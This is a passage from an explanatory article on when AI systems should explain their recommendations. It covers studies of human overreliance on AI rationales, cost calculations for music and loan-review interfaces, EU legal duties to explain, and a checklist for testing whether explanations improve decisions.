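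Designers can also combine these approaches. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022), a review of 58 studies of end users, describes automatic explanations with more information available on request. *Wait, But Why?* (Robertson, Kokkinakis and colleagues, 2021) tested something closer to a trigger. In the study, 111 players of the video game Dota 2 watched a ten-minute match, and two of the three groups also had a map where markers appeared when something notable happened. Viewers who could click a marker for a short note on *what* had happened remembered the match better than those with no map. Viewers who got detailed notes on *why* it had happened reported more mental effort than those with no map. The study tested memory and did not involve decisions, but it supports keeping explanations short when people are busy watching something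 else.

### Twenty million recommendations a day

Suppose a music service shows 20 million recommendations a day. If it puts a reason under each one and listeners spend two seconds reading it, the reasons take up about 11,100 hours of attention a day. If the service instead offers a 30-second explanation that listeners open for 0.5% of recommendations, the explanations take about 830 hours. Listeners would have to open them for 6.7% of recommendations to spend as much time as they would reading every automatic reason. Many listeners will ignore the automatic reasons, though, and reading only 7.5% of them would also take about 830 hours.

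Whether the time is well spent also depends on how much time the explanations save. Assume that one recommendation in 20 looks odd. Assume also that a short reason has a 10% chance of sparing the listener a minute of a song they dislike when the recommendation looks odd, and a 1% chance otherwise. Finally, assume that the longer explanation has a 20% chance of saving five minutes, because it lets the listener remove the children's songs a nephew played.

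| Design | Hours spent per day | Hours saved per day | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-second reason on every item | 11,111 | 4,833 | −6,278 |
| Two-second reason on odd items only | 556 | 1,667 | +1,111 |
| 30-second explanation, opened for 0.5% of items | 833 | 1,667 | +833 |

The second row holds only if the service can tell which items will look odd. If it picked a million items at random, their reasons would save about 240 hours but take 556. The service should therefore test its trigger before relying on it, for example by asking a few hundred listeners which recommendations surprised them.

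A short reason can also steer people. In two experiments with a total of 529 people, *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) kept the recommender the same and varied only the wording of its reasons. When the reason just stated that an option was sustainable, people's choices stayed at chance. Describing the option's good consequences, or saying that other people choose such options, roughly doubled the odds of a sustainable choice. If half of people would have chosen sustainably anyway, doubling the odds raises the share to two thirds. A music service could use the same kind of wording to promote songs on which it pays lower royalties, and the extra plays would make the explanations look successful.

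Based on these figures, the service should put a link on every item, a short explanation on the unusual ones, and a control beside the longer explanation. It can leave the remaining 19 million recommendations unexplained unless someone asks.

### What 228 evaluators did with the AI's reasons

A useless reason wastes two seconds of a listener's time, but a persuasive one may lead an overseer to stop looking for errors, as the study of 228 evaluators that Wright reported seems to show. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes that study. The evaluators decided which of 48 entries to a health equity contest should go on to the next round. The contest was run by MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: working alone, seeing a recommendation from the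 language model GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, and seeing such a recommendation with a written rationale.

Wright calls all 228 participants experienced, but Lane and colleagues classed only 72 as experts, because they had ties to MIT Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers. The other 156 were community screeners. So the study is weaker evidence about seasoned professionals than "experienced" suggests, although the effects were similar in both groups.

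Evaluators with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When the AI advised failing an entry on objective criteria, which concern facts, including a rationale made no significant difference to whether evaluators followed the advice. On subjective criteria, where evaluators had less to check a rationale against, they followed the advice 12 percentage points more often when it included one.

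In both versions of the study, adding an explanation made decisions no better than the recommendation alone, but the versions differ on whether recommendations with explanations were better than no advice. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, analysed 3,002 decisions and found that recommendations improved decisions with or without rationales. The 2026 version, as Wright quotes it, reports an improvement only from recommendations without explanations. When explanations were included, evaluators more often rejected entries that an expert panel would have advanced.

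*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone, describes a panel of four experts. A "wrong" rejection therefore means that an evaluator disagreed with those four, and nobody knows which projects would have succeeded. The summary also reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not it gave reasons, compared with 54% when they hadn't seen its advice. The harm came from rejections, so an overall agreement rate would have hidden it.

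Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* summarises an earlier version of the study and calls explained advice particularly effective for subjective criteria, because evaluators followed it more. The later versions treat the same behaviour as a problem. A product team could make the same mistake by counting accepted recommendations as success.

The evaluators' mouse movements suggest that some of them did scrutinise the advice. Those who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failing an entry were more likely to override the AI, especially if they had a rationale to examine. They may have clicked because they were already sceptical, so making people click might not lead to more overrides.

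### Reasons that a reader can check

Explanations don't always make people worse at catching errors. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Feng and colleagues in which explanations didn't help on one task but did on another. In the first, 27 people answered visual puzzles three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after reading or viewing its explanation. They were right 37.0%, 49.8% and 48.8% of the time. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy.

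In the second, 80 people answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test. Those who got a language model's explanation with its answer were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer and 60% for the model itself.

A likely reason is that some explanations are easier to check than others. Someone told that an argument confuses correlation with cause can reread the passage and see whether it does, and the highlighted paths in the maze experiments were similarly easy to check. A verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check because the reader has to translate it back into shapes. But the task, the model and the style of explanation all changed between the two experiments, and each group on the logic questions had only 20 people, so this idea still needs a direct test.

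Whether someone can check an explanation also depends on what they know. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports a study of skin-cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

One remedy is to give arguments both for and against the AI's answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, meaning the share of wrong answers among those that people judged correct. False trust was very high when people read only the arguments for the AI's answer, and lowest when they also read the arguments against it.

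An explanation can also help by exposing a particular fault. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports such a benefit in parole decisions. The researchers simulated both the AI's advice and the explanations to control how biased the advice was. A lender whose model has a subtler bias, or one that its explanations miss, may not get the same benefit.

### Making people think before they see the advice

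A designer can also change when people see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. One made people answer before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked. These designs, called cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and its explanation straight away.

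People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a team that chose by user satisfaction would reject the most effective designs. The designs also helped people more if they had a high "need for cognition", which Harvard's engineering school describes as enjoying analytical thinking. They may therefore be least helpful to the people who most need prompting to think.

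Later work has tried to reduce the effort this takes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) predicts the choice a person would probably make and explains how the AI's choice differs from it. This addresses the person's own reasoning without making them write it down first, but it depends on guessing that reasoning correctly.

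*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared conventional explanations with "evaluative" support, which helps people weigh the options, in a task about reporting illegal online content. When the AI was right, people with evaluative support were slower and chose correctly 82.0% of the time, compared with 86.7% for those with conventional explanations. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell less overall with evaluative support, but people who saw advice that was too broad still removed too much.

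### A screen for the loan reviewer

Those figures show why a lender shouldn't make its reviewers think first about every application. Suppose thinking first raises the share of wrong recommendations they reject from 30% to 50% but lowers their accuracy on correct ones by 4.7 percentage points, the gap in the content-reporting study. (The gap may have been partly chance, and the other figures are invented.) If the AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 applications, the reviewers will catch 20 more of its errors but make about 42 more mistakes on its correct recommendations.

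The balance depends on how often the AI is wrong. If w is that share, and both kinds of mistake cost the same, thinking first pays when

w × 20 > (1 − w) × 4.7

which means when w is above about 19%. Few lenders would use a model that was wrong that often on all applications, but it could easily be wrong that often on those near the cut-off. In 1,000 applications where the AI is wrong 30% of the time, thinking first prevents 60 mistakes and causes about 33. At $2,000 a mistake, the difference is worth about $54,000. Three extra minutes per application, at $60 an hour, cost $3,000.

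For routine applications, the lender could show the recommendation with two or three facts that the reviewer can verify, such as an unpaid debt with a link to the record. A statement such as "The overall profile suggests elevated risk" gives the reviewer nothing to look up. For applications near the cut-off, or with documents the model hasn't seen, the screen could hide the recommendation until the reviewer has entered a decision and a sentence of reasons. It could then show the case for and against. The lender should treat a small random sample of routine applications the same way, because otherwise it won't find out what these criteria miss.

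Like the others, this design can become less effective over time. Reviewers may learn to type "insufficient income" on every application, or enter a guess and switch to the AI's answer when it appears. The lender can spot both habits in its records and confirm them by planting applications with known errors.

Some information should appear without a click. Chan's participants avoided explanations that might have revealed the influence of race or gender, and Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) quotes his conclusion that explainability can't be left entirely to individual choice when people have incentives to stay ignorant. He recommends training and incentives for employees to review explanations and document what they find. A lender could also send warnings about possible discrimination to staff whose bonuses don't depend on the loans.

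### What European law requires whether or not people ask

In the EU, the law settles part of the design.

| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Give people who ask meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them | Applies |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | State a recommender's main parameters, and any options for changing them, in the terms and conditions | Applies |
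| AI Act, Article 13 | Make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the AI's role in a high-risk decision, and the decision's main elements, to affected people who ask | Unclear |

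In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what explanation of an automated decision people can demand under Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually been used to produce the result from her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

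The duty covers decisions made solely by automated means, but adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily remove it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as a solely automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

The Digital Services Act requires much less of the music service. Article 27 requires a general description of the recommender, not a reason beside each song. The article covers online platforms, which store and publish what their users provide, so a service that only streams licensed music may fall outside it. Small companies are mostly exempt.

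An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 gave stand-alone high-risk systems another 16 months, until December 2027, to comply with the AI Act, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AI built into products such as medical devices has until August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A lender could therefore keep using an old scoring model without having to meet Articles 13 and 14.

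Article 86 of the Act was not postponed, and its start date of 2 August 2026 has passed. But it gives rights only over high-risk systems, and the rule defining them has been postponed. A lender could therefore argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027. Preparing answers now would be safer, especially since Article 15 of the GDPR may already require much the same information.

According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the Act's "transparency obligations" require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and to mark or disclose certain AI-generated content. These obligations, which have applied since August 2026, are easily confused with duties to explain, but a chatbot can meet them without giving a reason for anything it writes.

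### Should the law require explanations that few people read?

A low request rate is a poor argument against a right to an explanation. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 people a year and 0.5% of them ask why. One of those 500 discovers that the system treats one employer's payslips as a gap in employment. Correcting the mistake might help 3,000 other applicants who never asked. The person who asked gains only her own loan, so people will ask less often than would be best for applicants as a whole. The lender also has little reason to invite disputes. A legal right at least ensures that applicants can ask and that the lender keeps the records it needs to answer.

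Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, use an economic model to argue that regulation can require too much explanation. In the model, two competing firms, such as lenders, choose first how much to explain, then the quality of their product, and then its price. Customers differ in how much they value quality and explanations. The model assumes that explaining is free and that nobody uses explanations to copy or attack the system, so any harm in the model must have another cause.

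Requiring full explanations can still leave both firms and consumers worse off. When firms can differ in what they explain, they can serve customers with different tastes and avoid price wars they couldn't sustain. Requiring both to explain everything takes away some of that freedom. Explanations that customers value also let firms raise their prices. If both lenders charged $10 more, for instance, a borrower who never reads explanations would lose $10.

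In the same model, mandatory explanations often make society better off, so the results count against requiring the maximum level of explanation but not against all mandates. Mohammadi and colleagues also consider a rule under which the regulator sets a level of explanation and firms decide whether to offer it. In some conditions this rule does as well as a mandate, and so does an unregulated market.

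That is a good case for leaving the choice to companies that recommend music, since a dissatisfied listener can switch. It is less convincing for credit. Customers in the model know each firm's quality and price before they buy, while a loan applicant learns that she needs reasons only after the lender has refused her. The model also counts an explanation's value only to the customer who receives it, not to the other 3,000 people with misread payslips. A duty to give short, specific reasons with every refusal, and more to anyone who asks, would protect them without requiring the full transparency that causes harm in the model.

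### A checklist for judging an explanation by the decisions it improves

1. Name the decision that the explanation should improve, who makes it, and who pays for a mistake. If there is no such decision, say what else the explanation is for, such as meeting a legal duty.
2. Collect test cases with known answers, and include errors the AI has really made where possible.
3. Randomly assign who sees the explanation, and give some people no AI advice at all. If the design also requires written reasons, test that part separately. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) did this by having 65 students justify every AI writing suggestion they accepted or rejected, while another 65 made the same choices without giving reasons.
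4. Count the wrong recommendations people reject and the correct ones they reject, and weight each by its cost. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in rejected errors takes about 90 wrong recommendations per group, and more if each reviewer judges several.
5. Check that the explanation is true by changing the factor it cites and seeing whether the output changes. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tested eight language models this way and found that the factors they cited matched the measured influences only in part.
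6. Ask people how sure they are. If their confidence rises and their accuracy doesn't, rewrite the explanation or remove it.
7. Read clicks together with outcomes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a proposal for home-search websites, treats low use of explanations combined with high acceptance of recommendations as the most reliable numerical sign of misplaced trust. As with approval prompts, those figures mean little until you check how often the accepted recommendations were wrong.
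8. For affected people, count corrected records, successful appeals and later approvals, and find out whether those who never asked had errors in their records too.
9. Repeat the test after three months of ordinary use, when people have had time to form habits.
10. Decide before the first test what result would make you withdraw the explanation, since a team that has spent months writing one will find reasons to keep it.
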